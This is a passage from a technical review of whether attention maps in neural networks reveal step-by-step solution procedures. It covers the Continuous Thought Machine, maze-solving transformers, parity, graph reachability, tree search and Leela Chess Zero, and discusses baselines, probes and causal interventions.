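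Entropy also depends on whether the researcher averages the heads before or after computing it. If each of the CTM's 16 heads put all its weight on a different location, every head's entropy would be 0, but the entropy of their averaged map would be 0.60. The order doesn't affect attention mass.

None of these measures captures movement. For that, a researcher can number the cells along the path and compute the rank correlation between the tick and the position attended to at that tick. With $n$ ticks and no ties, this is

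$$r = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where $d$ is the difference between a tick's rank and the rank of its position. If attention visits positions 1, 2, 4, 3 and 5 over five ticks, the differences are 0, 0, −1, 1 and 0, and $r$ is 0.9. Steady movement from start to goal gives 1, and steady movement from goal to start gives −1. However, a trace that skips half the path also gets 1 as long as it never goes back, so the correlation needs the attention mass beside it.

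The correlation can also be ambiguous on the CTM's grid, because where the path doubles back, one location can contain two distant moves, such as the 12th and the 60th. The researcher then has to decide which of them the attention is on. Choosing the one closer to the position at the previous tick builds in the steady progress that the correlation is supposed to test, so it would be safer to leave such locations out.

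The 75 ticks aren't independent observations. The CTM's attention tends to stay near where it was a tick earlier, so any slow drift from one side of the maze to the other could correlate strongly with the path. A standard significance test would greatly overstate the significance of that correlation. A better test compares each trace with the paths of other mazes whose start and goal lie in similar places. If the trace matches those paths almost as well, it is following the general direction from start to goal rather than this maze's corridors.

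### A match of 2.5 times chance that may mean nothing

The 5×5 maze below has 13 open cells. Seven of them are on the solution path, which runs from S through the cells marked P to G. The cells marked o are dead ends.

```
S P P o o
# # P # #
# # P P G
# # o # #
o o o # #
```

Suppose 0.70 of a network's attention falls on the path. Evenly spread attention would put 7/25 = 0.28 there, so the lift is 0.70/0.28 = 2.5, which seems like strong evidence of path-following.

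But a network that attended evenly to all open cells, with no information about where the path goes, would put 7/13 = 0.54 of its attention on the path, which is 1.9 times chance. Relative to this wall-avoiding baseline, the lift is 0.70/0.54 = 1.3.

Attention to nearby open cells could account for even this remainder. If attention is spread evenly over the open cells within two moves of the third cell in the top row, where the first dead end branches off, it covers seven cells, five of them on the path. The path then gets 5/7 = 0.71 of the attention, so a network that attended to whatever was open and nearby would match the path as well as the one in the example. A claim that attention follows the path therefore needs a comparison of path cells with off-path cells at the same distance from the current position. For a single tick, the current position could be the brightest location in the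 previous tick.

A wrong branch of equal length gives a sharper comparison, because it holds both openness and distance fixed. From the same junction, the path continues down and the dead end continues right, each for two cells. If the two path cells get 0.30 of the attention and the two dead-end cells get 0.10, neither avoiding walls nor staying nearby explains the difference. One junction isn't enough, since the network might prefer turning to going straight, but such preferences should average out over many junctions. The branches also need to be fairly long, because a dead end of one or two cells may be visible within a single feature vector, and the network could then rule it out without following the branch.

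### Other networks and other mazes

An untrained network, with random parameters, also produces attention maps. Its feature vectors still differ between corridors and walls, the red start pixel still stands out, and in a CTM the queries would still change gradually. The network may therefore produce a smooth trace that is related to the maze, so training accounts only for how much better a trained network's trace matches the path.

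The LSTMs that Darlow and colleagues trained, which failed after about 20 moves, would also make a useful comparison. If their attention still ran along the whole path, following the path would have little to do with solving the maze. The maze sections of the paper show no attention maps for these LSTMs. Mazes that the CTM gets wrong could be just as informative, because the predicted route then differs from the correct path. Attention could follow the predicted route, which would tie it to the network's answer, or it could stay on the correct path, which would mean that the network fails to use what it reads.

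The choice of mazes matters at least as much as the choice of measure. Darlow and colleagues call one of their two main examples "quintessential" and use the other to show attention continuing beyond the hundredth move. By contrast, they drew the photograph examples in their main figure at random. Their website has more mazes and a demonstration anyone can try, which makes cherry-picking less of a worry, but visitors must still judge the match by eye.

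An example attention map can show a much larger difference than the average, as one does in the study by Shen and colleagues. The study's three example maps for mazes all come from one head in the first layer. In one of them, an L-update puts almost all of its attention on the four neighbours of a path cell, while the H-update spreads its attention more widely. Averaged over the eight heads of that layer and over the test mazes, L-updates give those four neighbours less than 0.02 more attention than H-updates do. The example may come from an unusual head, an unusual maze or both.

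The two studies differ a lot in which of these comparisons they report:

| | Darlow and colleagues | Shen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical measure | none for mazes | attention per cell, normalised entropy |
| Comparison with all open cells | no | no |
| Comparison at equal distance | no | yes, for cells the network got wrong |
| Wrong branch of equal length | no | no |
| Untrained network | no | no |
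| Mazes | chosen examples | 1,000 test mazes, with 95 percent intervals |

The equal-distance comparison showed that L-updates gave extra attention to wrong cells only because those cells were close, which changed the interpretation of Shen and colleagues' result. The missing comparisons matter less for their main claim, that L-updates attend more locally than H-updates, because they compare the two updates at the same cells of the same mazes, where the walls are identical. Their measurements don't show whether attention moves along the path, because they record where path cells attend but don't trace attention from one step to the next.

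The comparisons matter more for the CTM, though the pictures are some evidence even without them. In the published examples, the averaged attention makes no detours. If it chose at random between two exits at each of ten junctions, it would get all of them right in about one maze in 1,024. A tendency to avoid walls and stay nearby can't easily explain the lack of detours. But the test set has 5,000 mazes, so about five would look this good by luck, and the paper doesn't report how many do. Darlow and colleagues are unlikely to have picked out five lucky mazes, but the pictures could look the same whether the attention follows the path in nearly every maze or in half of them.

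A figure for that would also have to cover several training runs. The intervals Shen and colleagues report for attention reflect differences between mazes, not between separately trained networks. The attention of the two parity networks ran in opposite directions, so their rank correlations would average near zero, although each network followed a clear order.

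## What does attention look like in transformers that solve mazes?

The CTM's averaged attention gives one map per tick, whereas a transformer that receives a maze as text produces thousands of maps at once, one for every token in every head. Researchers looking for the heads that matter in mazes found some that look up which cells connect to which. These heads behave quite differently from the CTM's attention, which appears as a moving spot.

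### A maze as a list of connections

The maze-dataset library turns a maze into a sequence of tokens with four parts. First comes a list of connections, the pairs of neighbouring cells with no wall between them, in random order. The start, the goal and the solution path follow, with special markers between the parts. Each connection takes up four tokens: a cell, a connector, another cell and a semicolon. With the letters of the small maze from the first section in place of coordinates, the list could begin like this:

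```
F – J ;   A – S ;   I – E ;   C – B ;   ...
```

That maze has 11 connections, so its list is 44 tokens long. The rest of the sequence contains the start (S), the goal (G) and the path (S, A, B, C, F, J, K, G).

The network learns to predict each token from the ones before it. To test it, a researcher supplies everything up to the marker that opens the path. The network then adds the most probable next token, one at a time, until it produces the marker that ends the path. This procedure does not prevent the path from crossing walls. Each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens.

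### A head that attends to neighbouring cells

Ivanitskiy, Spies and colleagues (2023), in *Structured World Representations in Maze-Solving Transformers*, examined two transformers of this kind. They trained the smaller one, "hallway", on mazes without forks, where every cell has at most two connections. It has 1.2 million parameters in six layers of four heads. The larger one, "jirpy", learned from mazes with forks and has 9.6 million parameters in 12 layers of 16 heads. (A table in the paper's appendix swaps the two parameter counts.)

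To find the heads that matter, they used direct logit attribution. Each head adds its output to a running vector, called the residual stream, which passes from layer to layer. At the end, the model scores every possible next token by the dot product of this vector with the token's own vector. Since the running vector is a sum, a researcher can work out how much each head added to the score of the correct token:

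$$C_h = \text{output}_h \cdot \left(e_{\text{correct}} - \bar{e}_{\text{others}}\right)$$

Here $e_{\text{correct}}$ is the vector of the correct next token and $\bar{e}_{\text{others}}$ is the average vector of all the other tokens. For example, if a head's output is (2, 1), the correct token's vector is (1, 0) and the average of the others is (0, 1), then the contribution is (2, 1)·(1, −1) = 1, which is positive, so the head pushes the model towards the correct answer. Ivanitskiy and colleagues rescaled the outputs, averaged this contribution over many mazes, and then looked at what the interesting heads attended to.

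In hallway, one head in the last layer attends to earlier mentions of the current cell. Another head in the same layer, which Ivanitskiy and colleagues named an adjacency head, attends to the cells one move away. If the path had reached F in the lettered maze, such a head would attend to C and J. Across 200 samples, they found that nearly all of the head's attention went to cells one move away. A little went to cells three, five or more moves away, always an odd number. This is probably because the head also attends slightly to neighbouring cells on the other side of a wall. Such cells are always an odd number of moves apart, because every move changes the colour of the square, as on a chessboard. Attention maps drawn over the maze for five random examples show the same pattern.

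The measurement groups cells by distance, not direction, so it doesn't show whether the head attends more to J, which is ahead, than to C, which is behind. This hardly matters in a corridor, because the next cell is the only neighbour not yet on the path, and another part of the network could rule out the visited one.

If a researcher drew this head's map after every new token, the bright area would move along the route from start to goal, much like the CTM's. But it would move because the attention follows the current cell, which is just the last cell the model has written.

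*Understanding mesa optimization using toy models*, an earlier post from the same project, predicted a head like this. The team expected "lattice-adjacency heads" to pass on which cells are next to each other, and another circuit to find the current cell in the list and then look for the cells joined to it by a connector. They thought accounting for walls would require at least two layers of attention.

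The evidence that hallway uses its adjacency head is thin. Direct logit attribution is correlational, and a head can raise the logit of a correct token that the model would have chosen anyway. Ivanitskiy and colleagues left ablations (switching a head off to test its effect) to future work, and in the workshop version of their paper, *Linearly Structured World Representations in Maze-Solving Transformers*, they describe the evidence for adjacency heads as "preliminary".

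Hallway isn't a very good maze solver either. On new 6×6 mazes of the kind it trained on, only 54.3 percent of its paths stayed within the corridors, and 38.3 percent were exactly right. A model can therefore attend to the right neighbours and still produce a path that crosses a wall. In the middle of a path, Hallway chose the correct next cell 97.3 percent of the time, but fifteen independent steps at that rate would all succeed only 66 percent of the time. Its first move was right in just 71.5 percent of cases.

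### Reading the whole maze from one token

Ivanitskiy and colleagues tested whether the larger model's activations encode the maze. They trained probes on the residual stream at a single token, the marker that opens the path. This is the last token the model receives before it starts generating the route, and it can attend to everything before it. Each probe predicts whether there is a wall on one side of one cell, such as above cell (2,3), by taking a dot product and checking whether the result exceeds 0.5. With four sides per cell, a 6×6 maze requires 144 predictions, all made from the same vector of 256 numbers.

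The probes worked best at layer 2, counting from 0, and in the best models they were right more than 90 percent of the time. Some of those answers require no information about the particular maze, since the outer walls are always there. In a loop-free 6×6 maze where every cell is reachable, guessing a wall at every outer edge and an opening everywhere else is right about 65 percent of the time. The probes did much better, so the marker's vector holds most of the maze's layout.

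Hallway had no clear linear map of this kind. *Structured Representations in Maze-Solving Transformers*, a poster on the same work by Ivanitskiy, Spies and colleagues, concludes more generally that such maps don't form in transformers that only need to follow paths. This is plausible, since a model following a corridor needs only the next cell. But the comparison involves one model of each kind, and the two differ in more than their mazes. Jirpy is eight times as large and twice as deep. It was also trained only to predict the path, whereas hallway had to predict the whole sequence, including the randomly ordered list. Any of these differences could explain why hallway has no map. Some of the other models the researchers trained did well without a map that a linear probe could read, though the very best had one.

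The map and the adjacency head therefore come from different networks, and the network with the adjacency head has no clear map. Later accounts tend not to keep the two separate. *Do LLMs Build Spatial World Models?* (2026), a study of language models on grid mazes, presents the map and the adjacency heads as a single finding in its related-work section and credits both to another team.

During training, jirpy's probe accuracy rose most sharply when its maze solving improved most sharply. Ivanitskiy and colleagues call this "suggestive but incomplete evidence" that the map matters to the model's behaviour, which probes alone can't establish.

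### Heads that build the map

The follow-up study explains how such a map gets into the network. Spies, Edwards and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks*, trained many transformers on loop-free mazes and chose the two best for close study. Both have six layers and about 19 million parameters. The main difference is how they encode the position of a token in the sequence:

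| | Stan | Terry |
|---|---|---|
| Position encoding | a learned vector for each position | rotary (turns queries and keys by an angle that depends on position) |
| Heads per layer | 8 | 4 |
| Mazes solved | 96.6% | 94.3% |
| First-layer heads that gather connections | 3 | 4 |

In both models, heads in the first layer gather each connection into the semicolon that follows it by attending one or three tokens back, where the two cells are. For the connection F – J, the semicolon's vector then contains the fact that F and J are joined. Using the semicolon makes sense because the network only attends backwards. F's vector can't include J, which comes later, but the semicolon comes after both.

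If the cells are coloured like a chessboard, one of Stan's heads reads mostly from the white cells, another reads mostly from the black ones, and a third splits its attention between the two or covers what the others miss. Every connection joins a white cell to a black one, so the first two heads can pick up both ends whichever is listed first. This division is less clear in Terry's heads.

Spies and colleagues observed the attention pattern by eye. They plot it for an example maze and describe it as typical of all the inputs they examined. They also calculated the vectors that the heads output when they attend to each cell, and in Stan the sizes of these vectors show the same chessboard.

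Stan's pattern changes oddly after position 100 in the sequence, where the heads begin to attend five and seven tokens back, to the cells of the previous connection. A 5×5 maze with every cell reachable has 24 connections, and the last semicolon is at position 96. Stan trained on such mazes and on sparsely connected 6×6 ones, so the change probably marks the point beyond which it had little or no training. Stan also fails when a maze has more connections than any it trained on.

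These connectivity heads can't trace a path, because the start and goal come after the list of connections in the sequence. The semicolon after F – J attends to its two cells without any information about where the route begins or ends, so changing only the start and goal leaves the attention at every semicolon unchanged. The heads also process all the connections in parallel within a single layer, so they don't move through the maze in any order.

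### Changing the map to change the route

Spies and colleagues then tested whether the model uses the map. To find where the activations store each connection, they first used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild the first network's activations from a larger set of features, under a penalty that keeps most features at zero. It rewrote the 512 numbers in the residual stream after the first block as 2,048 features, of which about 21 were active at a time in Terry and 28 in Stan. Replacing the original activations with the rebuilt ones left the models' behaviour unchanged, so the features hadn't lost anything important.

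To match features to connections, Spies and colleagues trained a decision tree for each connection to predict whether it had just appeared, using the features at a semicolon. In Terry, one feature per connection was enough. In Stan, each connection had two, one specific to it and one shared by all connections. They think this explains why earlier attempts to steer models like Stan with probes failed. A probe finds a single direction that mixes the two features, so pushing along it disturbs both.

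The researchers also tested whether the heads produce these features. They replaced a head's output at a semicolon with its average from mazes without the connection, over 500 examples, and measured how much the feature changed. In Stan, each head affected the features for the parts of the maze it reads from. In Terry, the heads also affected the features, but they couldn't see a clear division between heads.

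In their main experiment, Spies and colleagues changed the features and checked how the model's route changed. To add a connection, they switched its feature on at every semicolon in the list, since a connection that doesn't exist has no semicolon of its own. To remove one, they set its feature to zero. They did this for 200 examples per connection and counted a success when a model that had solved the original maze then behaved as if the maze had changed. In one example, they switched on the feature for a connection that was blocked by a wall, and Terry's new path went through that wall.

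Adding connections worked in 35 percent of cases for Stan. That is far from reliable, but the edit is crude, since it repeats the same connection dozens of times and leaves the shared feature unchanged. All removals failed for Stan because the test mazes contained an extra connection, which made them longer than Stan could handle even before the edit. These failures were unrelated to the map, so only Terry's results can support the report by Spies and colleagues that adding connections works better than removing them.

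This is much stronger evidence than the probes gave, because it shows that the heads write the features and that the features influence the route. But it concerns how the model represents the maze, not how it finds a path through it. The experiment on the heads also measured only their effect on the features, so it doesn't show directly how the route changes when a connectivity head fails.

### Could another head walk the path?

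The analysis of attention in the models Stan and Terry covers only the first layer. Stan has 40 more heads in its later layers, and the attention in one of them might still move along the route.

Stan makes one pass through its six layers before it writes its first move, so such heads would get at most six cells from the start if they advanced one cell per layer. A route through a 5×5 maze can take up to 24 moves, yet Stan solves 96.6 percent of its mazes. Later layers could cover more ground, for instance by joining connections into two-step links and then joining those into four-step ones. Their attention would then jump across the maze instead of tracing the route.

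Jirpy's errors suggest that it does much of the work of finding the route before it writes the first move, although it gets another pass for every token and could in principle work out the route as it goes. On new 6×6 mazes with forks, it got the first move right 86.7 percent of the time and the whole path exactly right 82.4 percent of the time. If the two samples are comparable, about three-quarters of its failures (13.3 of 17.6 percentage points) happened at the first move, when there is no written path for an attention head to follow.

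A transformer can solve mazes without any head that follows the path cell by cell, at least when the route has more cells than the network has layers. More layers or repeated passes would allow more steps, but they don't by themselves make attention move along the path. In the recurrent transformer of Shen and colleagues, all the path cells attend locally at the same time. A direct search for path-following heads in Stan or Terry would need a measure such as the share of attention on the route, which *The Depth Ceiling* (2026) applies to transformers that plan on graphs.

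### Paths that appear all at once

Some transformers draw the solution as a picture instead of writing it cell by cell. Medeiros (2026), in *TACIT*, trained one on a million pairs of maze images, each with an unsolved maze and the same maze with its route in red. TACIT is a diffusion transformer, which produces an image by changing it gradually over several steps. Most diffusion models start from random noise, but this one starts from the unsolved maze. In training, it receives a blend of the two pictures,

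$$x_t = (1-t)\,x_0 + t\,x_1$$

where $x_0$ is the unsolved maze, $x_1$ is the solved one and $t$ runs from 0 to 1. It has to predict the difference $x_1 - x_0$. To solve a new maze, it repeatedly adds a fraction of its predicted difference to the picture.

Medeiros measured how much of the correct route was visible at each of 50 steps, on 20 mazes. None of it was visible up to $t = 0.68$, 24.8 percent was visible at $t = 0.70$, and 99.6 percent at $t = 0.72$. The beginning, middle and end of the route appeared at the same step in all 20 mazes. He compares this to a sudden insight after long hidden work, and concludes that the network perceives the solution as a whole rather than searching for it step by step.

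A simpler explanation is that the route fades in steadily and the measurement has a threshold. In RGB, white is (1, 1, 1) and red is (1, 0, 0). If a path pixel moves in a straight line from white to red, its green and blue values at time $t$ are both $1-t$. They are 0.32 at $t=0.68$, 0.30 at $t=0.70$ and 0.28 at $t=0.72$. A program that counts a pixel as path once these values drop below 0.3 would detect no path pixels at $t=0.68$, some at $t=0.70$ and nearly all at $t=0.72$. The timing would be the same in every maze and along the whole route, which is what Medeiros reports.

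His other observations fit this explanation. He reports seeing a faint pink along the entire route in the intermediate pictures before $t = 0.3$, when the measured share was still zero. He also notes that the changes are close to linear, and that five steps give almost the same route as 100 (the overlap with the correct path is 96.9 percent with five steps and 97.3 percent with 100).

The network has to predict the full difference even at $t=0$, when the picture contains no trace of the route. The early pink suggests that it mostly succeeds, so much of the solving probably happens inside the eight layers of the first pass. We can't tell from the pictures how the layers do this. The route appears all at once, but the computation could still go through the maze in some order from one layer to the next. Medeiros credits the attention, which lets every part of the image read from every other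 part, but he measured no attention weights.

Video models also fix the route early in generation. *Video Models Reason Early* (Newman, Zhu and Russakovsky, 2026) gave two general-purpose video generators a picture of a grid with frozen lakes and asked for a video of an elf walking to a gift. These models start from noise and remove it from all the frames together. At any step, a researcher can decode the model's current estimate of the finished video. The early estimates are blurry but already show where the elf goes.

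For each guess, Newman and colleagues measured the movement in each grid cell and compared the result with the finished video. In Wan2.2-14B, the similarity averaged 93 percent by step 5 of 40 across 163 mazes of 4×4 cells, and was nearly perfect by step 10. HunyuanVideo-1.5 also settled within the first 10 to 15 percent of its steps. Adding noise to a half-finished video and continuing changed the route by at most 25 percent on this measure, while starting over from different noise changed it by 68 percent. The measure adds up movement over all the frames, so it captures which cells the elf visits but not their order.

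A route chosen early can still be wrong. On 4×4 mazes, videos chosen at random succeeded 40.7 percent of the time. Success rose to 90.7 percent when Newman and colleagues selected the videos with the most promising early guesses, using a program given the positions of the lakes and the gift, so the early route is a good indication of how the video will end. Success on longer routes stayed low, falling below 10 percent from 13 steps onwards, possibly because the videos were too short. On routes of 10 to 13 steps, success was 16 percent with early selection alone and 67 percent when the researchers also joined several videos end to end.

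The finished video shows the elf walking from start to goal one cell at a time, but the model drew the whole walk within its first few computation steps. The order of the frames therefore doesn't show the order of the computation. Newman and colleagues measured movement in the decoded videos, not attention, so their results don't show how the models choose a route.

A path-shaped attention trace appears again in *Continuous Memory Machines* (2026), which describes a network that combines the CTM's design with a memory transformer. The network runs for 50 ticks, and its best run solved 90.7 percent of new mazes completely. In the example maps, its cross-attention moves along the route as the CTM's does. Like the CTM, it reads the same picture many times without positional embeddings and produces a full list of moves at every tick. Other transformers solve mazes without a known trace of this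 kind, so the moving spot of attention probably has more to do with the repeated reading than with the maze task.

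## Do attention maps show solution steps in puzzles other than mazes?

The CTM's attention moves in a similar way when it solves a puzzle with no path, as expected if the movement comes from reading the same input repeatedly. However, two networks that solved the same puzzle equally well moved their attention in opposite directions. In other networks, attention follows several branches at once, moves from the goal back to the start, or connects the current chess move to a later one. The causal evidence is strongest in the networks whose attention least resembles movement through a maze.

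### Parity: the same answer from either end

In the parity task, the CTM gives a running answer at each of 64 positions: 1 if the number of −1s so far is even, and −1 if it is odd. One way to do this is to start with the answer 1 everywhere and, for each −1 in the row, flip the answers at that position and all later ones. Here is the procedure on a row of five values, first from left to right and then from right to left:

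```
values              1 -1 -1  1 -1

forward
after position 1    1  1  1  1  1
after position 2    1 -1 -1 -1 -1
after position 3    1 -1  1  1  1
after position 4    1 -1  1  1  1
after position 5    1 -1  1  1 -1

backward
after position 5    1  1  1  1 -1
after position 4    1  1  1  1 -1
after position 3    1  1 -1 -1  1
after position 2    1 -1  1  1 -1
after position 1    1 -1  1  1 -1
```

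Both orders give the same result because the order of the flips does not matter. If the procedure works forward, each answer is final as soon as it reads that position, but if it works backward, no answer is final until the last step, when it reads the first value, on which every answer depends.

In the plots by Darlow and colleagues, the attention of a CTM with 100 ticks moved from the beginning of the row to the end, and its certainty about each position rose as attention reached it. In a CTM with 75 ticks, attention moved from the end to the beginning, and the answers at most positions became accurate together in the last few ticks. Darlow and colleagues interpret the backward order as a form of planning, in which the network builds an understanding of the data before it decides. The late answers are weak evidence for this, since any network that reads the row backward has to wait for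 the first value.

The number of ticks doesn't determine the direction in which attention moves. The two successful runs mentioned earlier both had 75 ticks and differed only in their random starting points, yet their attention moved in opposite directions. The third run showed another attention pattern and never solved the task completely. An attention trace therefore describes how one trained network handles a task, and may reveal little about what the task requires. If Darlow and colleagues had trained only one of these networks, readers could easily have mistaken its direction for the natural way to compute parity.

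The individual heads also differ. Most move steadily along the row, but some hardly move, and some attend only to 1s or only to −1s. A head that attends only to −1s would suit the flipping procedure, which ignores the 1s. It might also help explain a failure that Darlow and colleagues report on a row with no −1s. That row requires no flips, but the head's weights must still add up to one, so it has to attend to some of the 1s. A simpler explanation is that the training data almost certainly never included such a row, which comes up once in $2^{64}$ random rows.

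The evidence for a step-by-step procedure is that attention, certainty and accuracy change together over the ticks. This is better evidence than an attention map alone because it connects the attention to the network's answers. But Darlow and colleagues don't report blocking the attention in this task, so the evidence is only correlational.

### Graph reachability: several branches at once

A network can follow several routes at once. In *Reasoning by Superposition*, Zhu, Hao and colleagues (2025) studied transformers that receive a list of edges (one-way connections between nodes) and must decide which of two candidate nodes can be reached from a starting node.

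Language models often solve such problems by writing out intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought. Each written step is a particular token, so the model has to choose one node at a time. In a continuous chain of thought, the model feeds its output vector straight back in as the next input instead of choosing a token. This vector, called a thought, can represent several nodes at once.

Suppose the edges are the following, and the question is whether R leads to G or to H:

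```
R → A → C
R → B → D → G
X → H
```

A search that follows one path might go from R to A and C, get stuck, return to R, and then take B, D and G. A parallel search moves along both branches together:

| Thought | Newly reached nodes | Nodes in the thought | Weight of each node |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | R | R | 1 |
| 1 | A, B | R, A, B | 0.58 |
| 2 | C, D | R, A, B, C, D | 0.45 |
| 3 | G | R, A, B, C, D, G | 0.41 |

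The third thought contains G but not H, so the answer is G. The weights come from a construction by Zhu and colleagues, in which thought $c$ is an even mixture of the vectors $u_v$ of all the nodes $V_c$ within $c$ steps of the start:

$$t_c = \frac{1}{\sqrt{|V_c|}} \sum_{v \in V_c} u_v$$

They proved that a transformer with two layers can compute this. The first layer copies each edge's two nodes into a marker after that edge. In the second layer, the current thought attends to every edge that leaves a node it already contains, and adds the nodes at the other ends. A final step removes noise and evens out the weights. When the example network produces thought 2, it would ideally give a quarter of its attention to each of the edges R→A, R→B, A→C and B→D. The attention map would then have no single bright spot, and its centre of mass would lie between the branches.

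Zhu and colleagues then trained a two-layer network on questions that take three or four steps. It answered almost all of them correctly, while the same network with a written chain of thought, or with none, got about 75 percent right, and guessing would get 50 percent. Even a 12-layer network with a written chain of thought reached only 83 percent. They measured how much attention the average edge of each type received in the second layer, summed over the eight heads:

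| Type of edge | Thought 1 | Thought 2 | Thought 3 | Thought 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves a node not yet reached | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| Leaves any reached node | 2.12 | 0.71 | 0.38 | 0.29 |
| Leaves a node on the frontier | 2.12 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.61 |
| Leaves a frontier node along the correct path | 2.54 | 1.72 | 1.67 | 2.23 |

The frontier consists of the nodes the search has just reached. The edges that leave it are therefore a subset of those that leave any reached node, and the edges along the correct path are in turn a subset of the frontier edges. The network nearly ignores edges it can't use yet, as the construction predicts. But its attention isn't even. By the fourth thought, the edge on the correct path receives 3.7 times as much attention as the average frontier edge. A picture that marked only the brightest edge at each step could therefore look like a single walk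 along the solution path and hide the other branches. (These are averages, and individual edges vary widely around them.)

The network's preference for the correct path doesn't seem to depend on having that path as its training target. Zhu and colleagues trained the network one thought at a time, and after $i$ thoughts it had to name the $i$-th node on the correct path. They then trained another network whose target was a random node exactly $i$ steps from the start. That network was also nearly perfect, and its thoughts weighted the nodes in a similar way. However, both networks learned to advance one step per thought because their training rewarded it. As with the CTM's curriculum, the pace of the search may depend heavily on the order in which the network learned the task.

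Zhu, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Superposition*, studied why the other branches survive when training shows only one correct path. They analysed a simplified version of the network, in which one number, $\mu$, sets how strongly a thought attends to the edges leaving its nodes. Each such edge raises the score of the node it leads to by an amount proportional to $\mu$. Suppose the correct next node has one incoming edge from the current thought and a wrong node has two. If each edge adds 1 to the score, the softmax gives the correct node 0.27 and the wrong one 0.73. If each edge adds 5, the correct node gets less than 0.01. A very large $\mu$ would commit the network to the wrong node just because more edges lead there. Zhu and colleagues proved that training on correct paths stops $\mu$ from growing without limit whenever the correct node has fewer incoming edges than the best-connected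 one.

In a trained network, the difference between the attention scores of frontier edges and those of other edges rose and then levelled off at about 60. This large difference separates frontier edges from all others, but attention could still be divided among several frontier edges. The same pattern appeared in the third and fourth thoughts when the network had so far learned to produce only two. This resembles how the CTM's attention continued past the hundredth move.

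The evidence is that the attention and thoughts of trained networks match the construction. A more direct test would be to remove one branch from a thought and check whether the network can still recognise goals at its end. Random starting points matter here too, though less than they do for parity. The search pattern was consistent across runs, but the attention route that turned the last thought into an answer varied.

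### Trees: from the goal up to the root

Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer*, found that a transformer had learned to search a tree by working back from the goal. This is easier than searching from the start, where the route can branch at every node, because every node in a tree except the root has exactly one parent.

They trained it on 150,000 random trees of 16 nodes. The network received a shuffled list of edges, a goal and the root, and had to write the path from the root to the goal. It had six layers with one head each, and solved 99.7 percent of 15,000 new trees. In the smaller tree below, the root is 1 and the goal is 6:

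```
        1
      /   \
     2     3
    / \   / \
   4   5 6   7
```

To write the first node after the root, the network works through its layers as follows:

1. In layer 1, the token for the lower node of each edge reads the upper node, so that one position now holds the whole edge. The last position in the sequence reads the goal, 6.
2. In layer 2, the last position looks for the edge that ends in 6. It finds 3→6 and copies 3.
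3. In layer 3, it looks for the edge that ends in 3. It finds 1→3 and copies 1.

The last position now holds the chain 6, 3, 1. The path has so far reached 1, so the next node must be 3, and the network writes it. It then makes another pass to write 6. Brinkmann and colleagues call the heads that climb the tree "deduction heads". Their attention moves from the goal to the root, one level per layer, although the network writes the path from the root to the goal.

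Five of the six layers can each climb one edge of the tree, so the last position covers at most five edges. For longer paths, the network also climbs from other nodes and stores those partial routes at tokens that carry no needed information, such as commas. If the last position holds the route from B down to the goal and a comma holds the route from A down to B, the network can join them. When this isn't enough, it uses a rule of thumb, favouring children of the current node that have children of their own.

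Brinkmann and colleagues tested this account in several ways. A probe could read complete edges from the expected positions with an F1 score of 1.00 after layer 1, compared with 0.11 before it. (F1 combines the share of a classifier's positive answers that are right with the share of actual positives it finds.) This confirmed that the information was there. They then used causal scrubbing, a kind of intervention, to test whether the network used the information as they had proposed. If the head in layer 2 passes on only the goal's parent, swapping its output between two trees where the goal has the same parent should make no difference, even if the trees differ in every other way. The researchers made these swaps, and applied the corresponding condition to each later layer. For paths of up to five edges, the network kept close to 100 percent of its performance, on a scale where 0 means uniform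 guessing. The swaps would have damaged the answers if the heads had been passing on anything else that mattered.

On longer paths, the account still fitted the first four layers, but the last two behaved differently. The researchers also replaced the contents of the working-memory tokens with those from other trees. This had no effect on paths of up to four edges, hardly any at five, and a clear effect on longer paths. This is what one would expect if the network needs these tokens only when the direct climb is too short to cover the path.

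Among these puzzles, the one Brinkmann and colleagues studied is the best case for reading an attention map as a sequence of solution steps. The map is unusually easy to read because each layer has only one head, which puts nearly all its weight on one token. The researchers analysed only edge lists that run from the leaves to the root, although the network had trained on shuffled lists. Their preliminary observations on other orders suggested similar mechanisms with minor variations.

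*Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent* (2025) constructs a transformer with only one layer, so the climb has to take place step by step in the output rather than across layers. The model writes the path from goal to root one node at a time, and produces the path from root to goal in two stages.

### Chess: from a later move to the present one

Solving a chess puzzle can require a player to foresee a sequence of moves, although there is no path on the board to trace. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) looked for such foresight in Leela Chess Zero, a chess engine that combines a neural network with an external search through possible moves. They used the network without the search. It takes in a position and gives each legal move a probability in a single pass. The network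 is a transformer with 15 layers of 24 attention heads each, and it treats each of the 64 squares as a token.

Jenner and colleagues collected about 22,500 chess puzzles that the network solves but a weaker version doesn't, so that simple rules of thumb were less likely to be enough to solve them. In one puzzle, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to capture it with a pawn, and White gives checkmate on the third move by moving a rook to h4. The network only has to choose the knight move, but that move is good only because of the rook move that follows.

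Their main method was activation patching. They made a small change to the board, such as removing a piece, that affected which move was best, and ran the network on the changed board. They then copied the activations for one square in one layer into a run on the original board. If the correct move became less likely, the network had needed the information stored there. In layer 10, patching the square where the third move lands reduced the log odds of the correct move, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability of 50 percent to 13 percent. Apart from that square, the changed square and the square where the first move lands, the most sensitive square in each puzzle reduced the log odds by only 0.55 on average, enough to lower 50 percent to 37 percent. The most important square shifted over the layers from the changed square to the third move's landing square, and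 then to the first move's landing square.

Head L12H12, in the twelfth layer, helps cause this last shift. In the example, it would move information from h4 to g6. Jenner and colleagues say that it moves information "backward in time", from a later move in the game to an earlier one. The head's attention map has 64 × 64 = 4,096 entries, and the entry connecting the squares of these two moves was the largest in only 29.8 percent of puzzles. Setting that entry to zero reduced the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10 percent of the puzzles, a much larger effect than removing the other 4,095 together.

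Other heads attend along the moves of a particular piece, such as all the squares a knight could reach. The researchers took the heads for the piece that makes the third move and blocked information leaving that move's landing square. This lowered the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60 percent of puzzles, while blocking the heads for other pieces had little effect. They also trained a probe that predicted the third move with 92 percent accuracy. The same kind of probe reached 15 percent on a network with random parameters, so the probe wasn't working out the move by itself.

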